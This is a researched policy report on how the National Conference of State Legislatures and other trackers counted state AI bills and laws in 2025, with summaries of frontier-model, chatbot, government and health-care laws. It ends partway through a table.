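# The National Conference of State Legislatures' count of state AI bills in 2025

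## What NCSL published about AI bills in 2025

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the association of US state and territorial legislatures, does research for its members and lobbies Congress on their behalf. Its staff also keep a public list of state bills on artificial intelligence (AI), which journalists, think tanks and lobbyists use for figures on what the states are doing. For 2025, they usually cite NCSL as finding that all 50 states introduced AI bills and that 38 enacted or adopted about 100 measures.

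State bills attract this attention partly because Congress has done little. In autumn 2025, Chelsea Canada, NCSL's program principal for technology policy, told a conference of state chief information officers that federal inaction was a key driver of state efforts, according to the trade news site PYMNTS. An "AI bill" here means any bill or resolution that a tracker lists as concerning AI. A tracker is a list of bills that an organisation keeps under its own inclusion rules, and NCSL's is one of several.

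### Researcher and lobbyist

NCSL was founded in 1975 and has offices in Denver and Washington. Legislators settle its positions on federal law at its summer meetings, and permanent staff in Washington then lobby for those positions, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *National Conference of State Legislatures* (2006). The volume of research work is much larger. NCSL's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) counts 2,505 research requests that year, compared with 37 formal letters and comments to Congress and the administration. Lobbying is still prominent in NCSL's mission statement, which commits it to protecting the states from "unwarranted federal preemption" (preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law). On its video site, NCSL offers "nonpartisan" research and also describes itself as "a formidable lobbying force in Washington, D.C."

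At NCSL, the people who count AI bills work closely with those who lobby on AI. On February 8, 2025, Canada and Barrie Tabin, a legislative director in NCSL's state-federal affairs office, briefed NCSL's task force on AI, cybersecurity and privacy in Tampa. Their slides, NCSL's *Federal Legislative Update* (2025), cover the new administration's executive orders and the committee chairs in Congress, followed directly by maps of state AI bills. Three months later, NCSL used its count in lobbying against the moratorium, a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Its May 14 press release (NCSL, 2025) cited the number of states that had taken up the subject.

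NCSL therefore has an interest in showing that states are active. It also has other constituencies. Its foundation had 307 sponsors in 2025, including corporations, unions and nonprofit organisations, which each paid from $10,000 to more than $50,000. The foundation passed on $3.4 million to expand NCSL's work beyond what state dues allow. A large bill count is also of limited use in defending state authority, since opponents can cite the same number as proof of a patchwork of conflicting rules. NCSL's lobbying role is more a reason to check what its figures cover than to suspect its staff of inflating them.

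### From filing to signature

A state bill counts as introduced once a legislator files it, even if nobody ever debates it. The chamber's leaders send it to a committee, and most bills never get any further. A bill that gets out of committee goes to a vote of the full chamber, then through the same steps in the second chamber (Nebraska has only one), and then to the governor. If the governor signs it, or in most states leaves it unsigned past a deadline, the bill becomes law and NCSL counts it as enacted.

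The governor can also veto the bill, which then dies unless the legislature overrides the veto, usually with a larger majority than it needed to pass the bill. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large AI models, after it passed both chambers. A bill that dies this way is counted as introduced but not as enacted.

One or both chambers of a legislature can pass a resolution to express a view or commission a study, but it usually lacks the force of law. NCSL describes a successful resolution as adopted, and uses "measures" to cover both enacted laws and adopted resolutions. However, NCSL's slides for a Vermont House committee, *AI Regulation and AI Government Use* (Canada, 2025), list a resolution under the heading "2025 Enactments". The resolution, New Jersey's AR 158, is an Assembly resolution about whistleblowers at AI companies, and it appears between a North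 Dakota law on harassment with robots and a New York law on automated hiring tools.

Most of the measures NCSL lists have not been enacted or adopted. *State Legislative Update* (Jaromin, 2025), a briefing on health bills by another NCSL specialist, gave the status of several on May 16. Indiana's HB 1620, which would have required health care providers to tell patients about their use of AI, had failed. Louisiana's HB 114, which would have barred providers from using AI to treat or diagnose patients independently, was still pending, as was a Texas bill to require state approval for AI mental health services. Each of these counts as one bill in the total of introduced bills.

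Most states run two-year sessions that start in odd-numbered years, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* by the legislative tracking firm MultiState. In many of these states, a bill that has not passed by December of the first year carries over into the second. New Jersey and Virginia start their two-year sessions in even-numbered years. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only every other year, so an unfinished bill there has no second year to carry over into. A carried-over bill can be introduced in 2025 and become law in 2026, so a reader who adds the two years together may count it twice.

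A law can take effect months or years after it is enacted. Colorado enacted SB 205, its broad law on high-risk AI systems, in 2024 with an effective date of February 2026, then postponed that date to June 2026.

### The web page and the database

NCSL published its 2025 list in two forms. The older one is a web page, "Artificial Intelligence 2025 Legislation", which probably went up between early February and late March, because the reading list at the Tampa briefing included only the page for 2024, and NCSL was already updating the new one on March 22. A repost on a legal research blog, beSpacific's *Artificial Intelligence 2025 Legislation* (2025), preserves the March 22 introduction, in which NCSL's staff gave totals and identified themes. They noted, for example, that legislators in at least eight states had introduced broad bills, similar to Colorado's, on high-risk systems, and that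 at least 19 states had bills on setting rents by algorithm.

The same introduction said the page covered "key legislation related to AI issues generally". NCSL separately tracked bills solely about facial recognition, deepfakes or autonomous vehicles. The March total therefore excluded those bills, which covered some of the busiest subjects in state AI lawmaking.

The second form is a searchable database of legislation from 2025 onward, which NCSL updates monthly. It is one of several NCSL databases that together track more than 40 topics across the 50 states. NCSL seems to have released it in late 2025 or early 2026. *AI Legislation Trends Across the States* (2025), a set of NCSL slides from September 9, refers readers to the web page and doesn't mention a database, but an NCSL speaker directed Arizona legislators to one in March 2026. Legislation from earlier years is on separate web pages,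 one for 2024, one for 2023, and one for 2019 to 2022.

Someone at NCSL has to rewrite the totals in the page's introduction, and they can go unchanged for months while the list grows. The database changes every month, so a search for 2025 bills can return a different number from the one a writer copied from the page.

### The totals, by date

NCSL's first total for the year, in the March 22 text, was at least 550 bills in at least 45 states and Puerto Rico. The text included no total for enactments, while many legislatures were still in session. The May 14 press release repeated the figure of 45 states and Puerto Rico. The May 8 and May 16 slides have identical tallies for every topic, which suggests that NCSL's staff used a single snapshot for at least part of that spring.

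NCSL published the 38-state figure in July. By then, all 50 states, Puerto Rico, the Virgin Islands and Washington, D.C. had introduced AI bills, and 38 states had enacted or adopted about 100 measures. The statement was still on NCSL's page in November, which has led many readers to mistake a midyear count for a full-year one. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) did so that February in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, which cited 38 states and roughly 100 new laws "in 2025 alone". The technology site Built In correctly placed the figure in the first half of the year, but named California's SB 53, on transparency for the largest AI models, as one of the two most notable laws of 2025. California's governor did not sign that bill until September 29, after the July count. Both articles also replaced NCSL's "measures" with "laws", although the count includes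 resolutions.

The number of bills kept rising through the autumn. Canada told the chief information officers of roughly 1,000 bills and about 100 enactments. *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), an October report from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy, puts the number of bills on NCSL's list at 1,033. The report divides those bills into ones with and without duties for industry, but the two groups add up to only 980, which leaves 53 unaccounted for.

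The highest total, "over 1,200 bills" tracked in the 2025 session, is also the least reliable. A policy associate from NCSL's elections program gave that figure to a committee of the Arizona House on March 5, 2026, and said that roughly 45 states had enacted or adopted AI measures. This account comes from Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws* (2026), a machine-written summary of the hearing that warns of possible errors. Its list of places with AI bills matches NCSL's earlier one, and a later NCSL total above 1,033 is plausible. There is no similar support for the claim about 45 states, which may be a mishearing or a confusion with the 45 states that had *introduced* bills by March 2025.

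### Why the totals moved

The count grew partly because many legislatures still had months left in their sessions in March. In September, a handful were still in session and New York's governor had significant AI bills waiting for her signature, according to MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025). The July count could not have included laws enacted later in the year.

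Newly introduced bills cannot explain all the changes in NCSL's counts. NCSL gives each bill one or more subject labels, and its slides show how many bills carried each label. Bills about private companies' use of AI rose from 202 in the May slides to 475 in September. Many legislatures stop accepting new bills early in the session, so much of that increase probably came from staff finding older bills or giving them more labels. Health bills rose only from 139 to 152 over the same months. Bills under "responsible use" fell from 116 to 100, and a running count of introductions can fall only if someone removes or relabels bills.

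NCSL's counts kept rising after most legislatures had adjourned. In early 2026, *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), an article from IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, cited NCSL for 589 private-sector bills in 2025, 114 more than in September. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)* (2026) used NCSL's data to count 168 health bills for the year, 16 more than on the September slide. Some of the additional bills will have come from legislatures that sit all year, and many others were probably introduced earlier but catalogued late.

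NCSL may also have counted more bills because it widened its scope. In March 2025 it left bills solely about deepfakes off the page. A year later, according to the machine summary, its speaker in Arizona named deepfakes among the topics of the 1,200 bills. If NCSL had merged the lists by then, the merger would raise the number of bills. It could also help explain the increase from 38 states to 45, which is large for the second half of the year, since most legislatures had finished by summer. The evidence is thin, however. The May slides already had a label for child pornography, with 38 bills, so NCSL may never have fully separated deepfake bills from the others.

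For anyone quoting NCSL, the date belongs with the number:

| As of | Introduced | Enacted or adopted | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 22, 2025 | At least 550 bills, in at least 45 states and Puerto Rico | No total | NCSL's page, in the repost by beSpacific |
| July 2025 (unchanged in November) | Bills in all 50 states, Puerto Rico, the Virgin Islands and Washington, D.C. | About 100 measures in 38 states | NCSL's page; Built In for the enactments |
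| Autumn 2025 | About 1,000 bills (1,033 in October) | About 100 | Canada, in PYMNTS; Future of Privacy Forum for the exact total |
| March 5, 2026, for 2025 | Over 1,200 bills, in the same 53 places | Measures in roughly 45 states | Machine summary by Citizen Portal |

"More than 1,000" is a safe figure for the number of bills in all of 2025. "Over 1,200" is probably closer to NCSL's current count, but it needs to be checked against the database or the recording of the Arizona hearing. For enactments, "about 100 measures in 38 states by July 2025" is safe, but that number is too low for the full year because it leaves out at least SB 53.

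## What counts as an AI bill, and whether 2025 was a record

No statute defines which bills count as AI bills, so each tracker sets its own rule. NCSL's rule in March 2025 was broad. It included AI bills whether or not they would regulate anyone, so study commissions, school programs and spending items all counted. It excluded bills solely about facial recognition, autonomous vehicles or deepfakes (images, audio or video that AI has made or altered to imitate real people).

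MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts as AI laws both Mississippi's SB 2426, on an AI study task force, and Connecticut's SB 1377, which allows tests of autonomous vehicles. The task force bill fits NCSL's rule, and NCSL has a topic tag for studies, but a bill purely about self-driving cars does not fit. Some bills on NCSL's list are only loosely related to AI. Canada's slides for the Vermont committee include a Colorado bill against price coordination between landlords, presumably because landlords can coordinate through pricing software.

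### The missing deepfake bills

Of the three exclusions, deepfake bills affect the count most. In 2025, MultiState counted 301 of them on a list that then held just over 1,000 bills. It also counted 68 deepfake laws. Excluding deepfakes removes more than a quarter of the bills and a much larger share of the laws.

NCSL kept AI legislation and deepfake legislation separate for some time. Its slides for a May 2024 task force meeting have a map for each. Citizen Portal's summary of the Arizona hearing suggests that NCSL had merged the two by March 2026.

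Merging two lists of bills would distort comparisons between years. NCSL's page had at least 550 bills on March 22, 2025. Almost exactly a year later, its tracker had over 800 for the new session, in 44 states and Washington, D.C., according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). A year's worth of deepfake bills would be enough to account for the difference of about 250. Readers can't tell from the totals alone whether legislators filed more bills or NCSL's staff merged two lists.

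Counts of states have the same weakness. The IAPP open letter *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (2024) reports 31 states with AI laws or resolutions in 2024 and, separately, at least 27 with deepfake laws. A state that passed only a deepfake law that year is missing from the 31. If it again passed only a deepfake law in 2025, a list combining both categories would show it as a newcomer.

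### One list, two percentages

NCSL's slides name its topic tags but don't define them, so the definitions below follow the plain meaning of the names. The last column comes from *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a Future of Privacy Forum report that charts the 1,033 bills on NCSL's list by category.

| Topic tag | Subject | May 2025 | September 2025 | Share in the Forum's chart |
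|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private sector use | Companies' use of AI | 202 | 475 | 10.5% |
| Government | Public agencies' use of AI | 154 | 251 | 12.5% |
| Criminal use | Crimes committed with AI | 110 | 195 | 8.8% |
| Education use | AI in schools and colleges | 132 | 165 | 10.6% |
| Health | AI in care and health insurance | 139 | 152 | 13.3% |
| Studies | Task forces and reports | 90 | 142 | 6.0% |
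| Notification | Telling people that AI is in use | 68 | 128 | 3.4% |
| Education training | Teaching people about AI | 85 | 127 | 1.6% |
| Responsible use | General duties of care in using AI | 116 | 100 | 5.9% |

NCSL's September slide has 17 tags, and their counts add up to 2,223. The list has a little over 1,000 bills, so the average bill carried about two tags. The 475 private-sector bills are 46% of 1,033. The chart by Gluck and colleagues puts private-sector use at 10.5%, or about 108 bills. Its shares add up to roughly 97%, which suggests that each bill has only one category in that chart.

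Arizona's HB 2175, one of the examples in Jaromin's briefing, shows how a bill can drop out of the private-sector share. It would stop health insurers from using AI alone to deny a claim. On a list that allows several tags per bill, it could count under both health and private-sector use. A chart with one category per bill can count it only once, and health is the more specific category. The numbers fit this explanation. The Forum's chart has about 137 health bills, compared with 152 on NCSL's slide, while its count for private-sector use is more than three quarters lower.

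About 46% is therefore the better figure for the share of bills that concern companies' use of AI, which is what most readers want to know. It is approximate because the slide is a month older than the total. The figure of about 10% covers only bills that concern companies and fit no more specific category, so a writer who quotes it as the share of bills about business understates that share by a factor of four.

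The largest category of AI bills depends on who sorts them. It is private-sector use on NCSL's slides and health in the Forum's chart. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, which sorts NCSL's list by its own themes, puts public-sector governance first with 223 bills.

The full set of tags adds to the evidence that NCSL relabelled bills during the year. Between May and September, the counts rose by 56% overall, but the count for private-sector use rose by 135%, while the smaller "judicial use" tag stayed at 31. The Forum's chart also has a category for oversight and governance, with less than 1% of the bills, that appears on neither of NCSL's slides. Staff may have revised the set of labels in the autumn, or the slides may have left out a small one. Only the database's edit history could show how much of the private-sector increase came from relabelling.

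### How many of the bills would bind companies

A bill tagged for private-sector use may not require anything of companies, so Gluck and colleagues also sorted NCSL's bills by industry obligation, meaning a duty on companies that develop or use AI. They found such a duty in 295 bills (30.1%) and none in the other 685 (69.9%).

The 53 bills in neither group make little difference to the share, which stays at about 30%. It would be 28.6% if none of them had an industry obligation and 33.7% if all of them did.

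Comparing the figure with NCSL's tags also shows that many bills about business would not have bound any business. NCSL put 475 bills under its private-sector tag, while the Forum's count of bills with duties is at most 348, even if all 53 unsorted bills are included. Some of the others would have clarified who is liable when AI causes harm, or set up a sandbox, a program in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

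The Forum's judgement of what counts as an obligation is its own, and it wrote the report for readers who have to comply with the laws. Another team might draw the line elsewhere. A result of 60% or 70% is still hard to imagine for a list with so many bills on studies, government use, crime and appropriations. (The share of *enacted* laws that bind companies is a separate figure.)

### Seven trackers, one year

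Other organisations' counts of AI bills for the same year range from 56 to 1,208, mostly because they were looking for different kinds of bills.

IAPP has the shortest list. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes its tracker as a list of cross-sectoral AI governance bills that apply to the private sector. That excludes a bill about AI in hospitals alone, and IAPP's *US state AI legislation* also places deepfake and other single-sector bills outside the tracker. The Future of Privacy Forum keeps a somewhat longer list, separate from its analysis of NCSL's. This list focuses on bills that could affect private companies, directly or indirectly, and leaves out hundreds that mention AI in passing, update criminal codes, support workforce training or establish task forces. It does not leave out every task force bill, since task forces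 still make up 7.5% of its categories.

By contrast, *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), MultiState's November analysis, defines "AI-related" broadly enough to include autonomous vehicles and facial recognition. Nearly half the laws it counts for the year concern deepfakes. The remaining lists come from the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab.

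| Tracker | Date of count | What it includes | Bills | Laws | Enactment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSL | October 2025 | General AI bills and resolutions; in March 2025, none solely on deepfakes, facial recognition or autonomous vehicles | 1,033 | About 100 measures | About 10% |
| MultiState | End of 2025 | Anything AI-related, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles included | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
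| Vanderbilt AI Law Lab | 2025 | – | 1,065 | 219 | 21% |
| Transparency Coalition | October 30, 2025 | AI-related bills | Nearly 600 | 73 | 12% |
| Brookings | June 2025 | AI bills grouped by topic, such as employment and health | 260 | 22 | 8% |
| Future of Privacy Forum | October 2025 | Bills that could affect private companies | 210 | 20 | 10% |
| IAPP | July 2025 | Cross-sectoral governance bills for the private sector | 56 | 6 | 11% |

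Timing explains little of the difference between trackers' counts. Brookings had counted 260 bills as of June, fewer than half as many as NCSL had listed by March. Timing matters more when comparing counts from the same tracker. MultiState's count rose from 1,136 bills in November, 136 of which had become law, to 1,208 bills and 144 laws in its year-end count.

The organisations also define a law differently. NCSL's measures include adopted resolutions. The Forum's 20 are bills that had passed both chambers, and Gluck and colleagues list only 11 of them as signed. The other nine were waiting for the governors of California and New York, who could still veto them. If only signed bills are counted, the Forum's rate falls from 10% to 5%. The Transparency Coalition (2025) counts only bills signed into law, and found 73 from 27 states.

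Although the bill totals differ by a factor of more than 20, six of the seven enactment rates lie between 8% and 12%. A narrower definition of an AI bill excludes laws as well as bills, so the rate varies less than either count. The exception is Vanderbilt, which counted about as many bills as NCSL but twice as many laws, probably because it used a looser test for what counts as a law or counted later. The estimate that about one in ten AI bills passed in 2025 is more reliable than any of the totals.

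The rate is less reliable for single topics because the numbers are small. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* lists 13 employment bills, six of which had already become law, and 29 bills on high-risk AI and automated decisions, only two of which had.

### The record of 2025

The year 2025 was the busiest for state AI legislation up to that point. MultiState offers the simplest comparison, because the same firm counted both years. It found 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024, then 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025. Even without deepfake bills, the 2025 total would be roughly 900, more than the 2024 total with them included. BSA (2024), the software industry's trade association, counted slightly more than MultiState for 2024, at 693 bills and 113 laws. It had counted only 191 bills for 2023.

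NCSL's own series has more gaps. According to NCSL's *Balancing Act* (2024), 18 states and Puerto Rico enacted laws or adopted resolutions in 2023. The open letter published by IAPP gives the same figure for 2023 and 31 states for 2024, and NCSL's July count for 2025 was 38. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan attribute to NCSL counts of 86 private-sector bills in 2023 and 589 in 2025. That growth is hard to interpret because NCSL's use of the private-sector tag changed so much within a few months of 2025.

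Counts of health bills are easier to compare across years, because the deepfake rule hardly affects them and their tag was fairly stable. Colorado Legislative Council Staff found 15 in NCSL's data for 2023 and 168 for 2025. Their three-year total of 247 implies 64 for 2024. The elevenfold increase from 2023 to 2025 is too large to be an effect of cataloguing.

In MultiState's figures, the number of AI bills rose by 91% from 2024 to 2025 while the number of laws rose by 45%, so the enactment rate fell from 16% to 12%. The year set records for both bills and laws, but many of the additional bills never got out of committee.

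The reported rise to all 50 states introducing AI bills in 2025 came mostly from four legislatures being back in session. BSA noted that 45 states considered AI legislation in 2024, when Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas were not in session, so only one of the 46 legislatures that met that year did not consider any.

States broke the 2025 record for bills in 2026. On April 14, 2026, an NCSL director told an Alaska House committee that legislators had already introduced 1,100 bills that year, according to Citizen Portal's *NCSL expert says states are racing to regulate AI* (2026), another machine summary. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from an advocacy group for startups, puts the count at more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. The latest NCSL totals, 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted, appear in Niparko's *AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a review dated November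 25 on a personal policy site. The number introduced is well supported, since Engine's figure is close to it, and it exceeds even the highest NCSL figure for 2025.

| Year | Bills, NCSL | Enacted or adopted, NCSL | Other trackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 86 on the private sector | In 18 states and Puerto Rico | BSA: 191 bills |
| 2024 | – | In 31 states, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands | MultiState: 634 bills, 99 laws; BSA: 693 bills, 113 laws |
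| 2025 | 1,033 by October; later over 1,200 | About 100 measures in 38 states by July | MultiState: 1,208 bills, 144 laws |
| 2026 | 1,539 by November | 280 | Engine: more than 1,500 bills |

It is less clear whether 2026 also has the record for laws. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports the count kept by the Center on Technology Policy at New York University. The Center had counted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, slightly fewer than the 121 by the same date in 2025. The 2025 count reached 159 by the end of the year.

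NCSL's 280 supports the opposite conclusion, and the second half of the year is unlikely to account for the difference. By the center's count, the states added only 38 AI laws after July 1 in 2025, and they would have needed 171 to get from 109 to 280. NCSL must be counting things that the center does not, possibly resolutions or data center laws. The center tallies data center laws separately and had counted 28 by July 2026. If Niparko copied the figure correctly, 280 is more than any tracker found for 2025, but it needs to be compared with a full-year 2025 total under the same NCSL rule. Until that comparison is made, 2026 is probably the record year for laws by NCSL's count, and whether it is the record by the center's count remains open.

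The year 2025 will probably stay ahead of 2026 in the number of states that enacted AI laws. Brennen gives 39 states by July 1, 2025, one more than NCSL had that month, and 46 by the end of the year. The year-end figure makes the "roughly 45 states" attributed to NCSL's speaker in Arizona much more believable than it looks on its own. By July 1, 2026, only 29 states had enacted AI laws, and just ten of the other 21 were still in session, so 2026 cannot get past 39 without special sessions or late signatures. Four states have no regular session in 2026, but leaving them out would still give 2025 at least 42.

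## What the states enacted in 2025

The best-known state AI laws of 2025 were signed after NCSL's July count of about 100 measures in 38 states. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on September 29 and SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on October 13. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, approved the RAISE Act, a law on the most powerful AI models, on December 19, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Including the RAISE Act would raise the number of measures but not the number of states, because New York had already enacted at least two other AI laws by the July count.

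### Frontier models

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" and has extra duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

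A large developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

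All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish a short report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model and hides an incident breaks the law without risking that penalty. The law also largely lets companies set their own safety standards. Each large developer writes a plan, and the state can penalise it for departing from that plan. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) said it would, and is still in force.

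The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was tougher than the amended law. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with one that follows SB 53 almost word for word in many sections. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the old and new penalties.

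| | California SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the most duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
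| Start date | January 1, 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The amended act is still stricter than SB 53 in some respects, but it has no whistleblower protections. Large developers must file a statement that names their main owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

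Illinois has since become the third state with a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027 and adds independent audits.

### Chatbots

At least five of the 2025 laws deal mainly with chatbots. Four of them require companies to tell users, at least in some situations, that the chatbot is AI. Of these four, California's and New York's laws cover companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship with the user. Maine's covers chatbots used in trade generally, and Utah's covers those that offer mental health support. New Hampshire's HB 143 makes operators of AI chat services criminally and civilly liable if they knowingly direct communication to a child in order to encourage sexual conduct, illegal drug use, self-harm or violent crime, according to *2025 Enacted AI Laws*.

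| Law | Main duties | In effect from | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if a user could be misled; keep a protocol on suicide and self-harm; add protections for minors | January 1, 2026 | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York A 3008 / S 3008 | Remind users regularly that they are talking to a machine; try to detect and respond to signs of self-harm | November 5, 2025 | Up to $15,000 a day |
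| Maine LD 1727 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if a consumer could mistake it for a person | September 24, 2025 | Treated as an unfair trade practice |
| Utah HB 452 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI; label advertisements; keep users' health information private | May 7, 2025 | Up to $2,500 per violation |

The protections for minors in California's SB 243 include a reminder every three hours to take a break and measures against sexual content. The law exempts customer service bots, video game characters and voice assistants. Maine's law requires less but covers many more businesses, including online shops with human-sounding support bots.

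Utah's law burdens companies but also offers them some protection. A supplier that documents its chatbot and keeps a detailed safety policy gains an affirmative defense, meaning it can escape liability in some cases by proving that it did so.

The New York, Maine and Utah laws all predate NCSL's July count. Such laws can be hard to find. New York's provision, for example, was part of the state's annual budget. Chip Dispatch reported in November 2026 that the state was already enforcing it.

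California and New York went further in 2026. In September, Newsom signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. On October 28, Hochul signed a ban on a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for minors. Levy (2026) describes both laws in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, an Associated Press report that gives January 1 as the New York law's start date. Chip Dispatch gives June 1, 2027.

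### Government use

States also enacted rules for their own agencies:

- **Kentucky's SB 4**, law since March 2025, creates a committee to oversee agencies' AI. Agencies must tell people when they use generative or high-risk AI to make decisions about them.
- **Texas's SB 1964** requires an ethics code for public bodies' AI and stricter standards for systems that influence important decisions. The governor signed it on June 20, 2025, according to the law firm Steptoe (2025), and it took effect that September.
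- **Montana's HB 178** bars state and local government from using AI to manipulate people's behavior or discriminate unlawfully. It also requires a human to review AI decisions that affect people's rights. It took effect in October 2025.
- **New York's A 433**, signed in February 2025, requires a public inventory of the automated tools that state agencies use to make decisions. It also protects the rights that public employees have under union contracts.

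Fines play little part in these laws, since a state would mostly be fining itself. They rely on disclosure and oversight instead.

A count of bills also misses rules on government AI that did not go through the legislature. By September 2025, at least 30 states had issued guidance on agencies' use of AI, according to NCSL, and some of it came from governors' orders or the agencies themselves. Over ten states had told agencies to list their AI systems.

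These laws can still affect companies that sell AI to the state, because an agency that has to assess or disclose a system will often need information from the vendor. The Future of Privacy Forum tracks some government bills for this reason, but excludes laws solely about government use from its list of enacted laws that affect industry.

### Broad laws and health care

Texas's HB 149, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, is the broadest state AI law enacted in 2025. It bans AI systems intended to encourage self-harm or crime, infringe constitutional rights or discriminate unlawfully. The law requires intent, so a worse outcome for one group is not enough to prove discrimination. The act also creates a sandbox for testing AI products.

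The governor signed it on June 22, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a fixable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that could not be fixed.

HB 149 is broad, but it requires less of private companies than its breadth suggests. According to *2025 Enacted AI Laws*, legislators removed many of the original bill's duties on private companies and kept others only for public bodies. The remaining rules for business are mostly prohibitions, and a company that does not intend to cause the harms they cover has little to change.

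The narrower laws on mental health care require more of the businesses they cover. Illinois's HB 1806 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and bars them from letting AI talk to clients as a therapist, make therapeutic decisions independently or detect clients' emotions. The governor signed it in early August 2025, too late for NCSL's July count, and it took effect immediately. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

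Nevada's AB 406, in effect since July 2025, bars companies from offering AI as a provider of mental or behavioral health care. Licensed providers may use AI only for administrative work, and schools may not use it for counselors' core mental health duties. Penalties reach $15,000. A company that sells a therapy chatbot may have to withdraw it from both states but could keep selling it in Utah with disclosures and privacy safeguards.

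Other states limited AI in health insurance. Maryland's HB 820 and Nebraska's LB 77 prohibit insurers and their reviewers from denying care based on an algorithm alone. Texas's SB 815 bars automated systems from making such denials at all.

### Passed, vetoed or merely adopted

Virginia's HB 2094, the High-Risk AI Developer and Deployer Act, shows why "passed" should not be used to mean "enacted". NCSL wrote on its page of March 22, 2025, as reposted by beSpacific, that Virginia had recently "passed" the act. Both chambers had passed it, but Governor Glenn Youngkin had until March 24 to act on it, according to IAPP's *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*. He vetoed the bill on March 24.

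The bill would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. It would have taken effect in July 2026, with penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025). After the veto, no state enacted a broad law of this kind in 2025. The bill was the most demanding one in NCSL's March text, and anyone who read that text as a list of new laws would have mistaken it for a law.

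NCSL's count includes resolutions, which create no legal duties. New Jersey's AR 158, which NCSL lists among the year's enactments, urges generative AI companies to make voluntary commitments to protect whistleblowers. It counts as one measure, as does California's SB 53, which forbids frontier developers to retaliate against whistleblowers.

The total of roughly 100 measures does not separate resolutions from laws, so the number of resolutions is unclear. According to PYMNTS, even NCSL's specialist described about 100 pieces of legislation as "enacted into law".

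New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amend it the following year, so one policy can produce two enactments. A 433 amended a law that Hochul had signed in December 2024, and the legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026. A tracker that counts every enacted bill would record both policies twice, in different years.

MultiState's 2025 list includes two Virginia laws signed in 2024 because the firm assigns them to the 2025 legislative session.

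### How many of the laws bind companies

*2025 Enacted AI Laws* gives the most detailed breakdown, covering the 136 laws that MultiState had counted by November 21, 2025. It found that only 26 impose duties on private developers of AI or private businesses that use it.

| Kind of law | Laws | Share |
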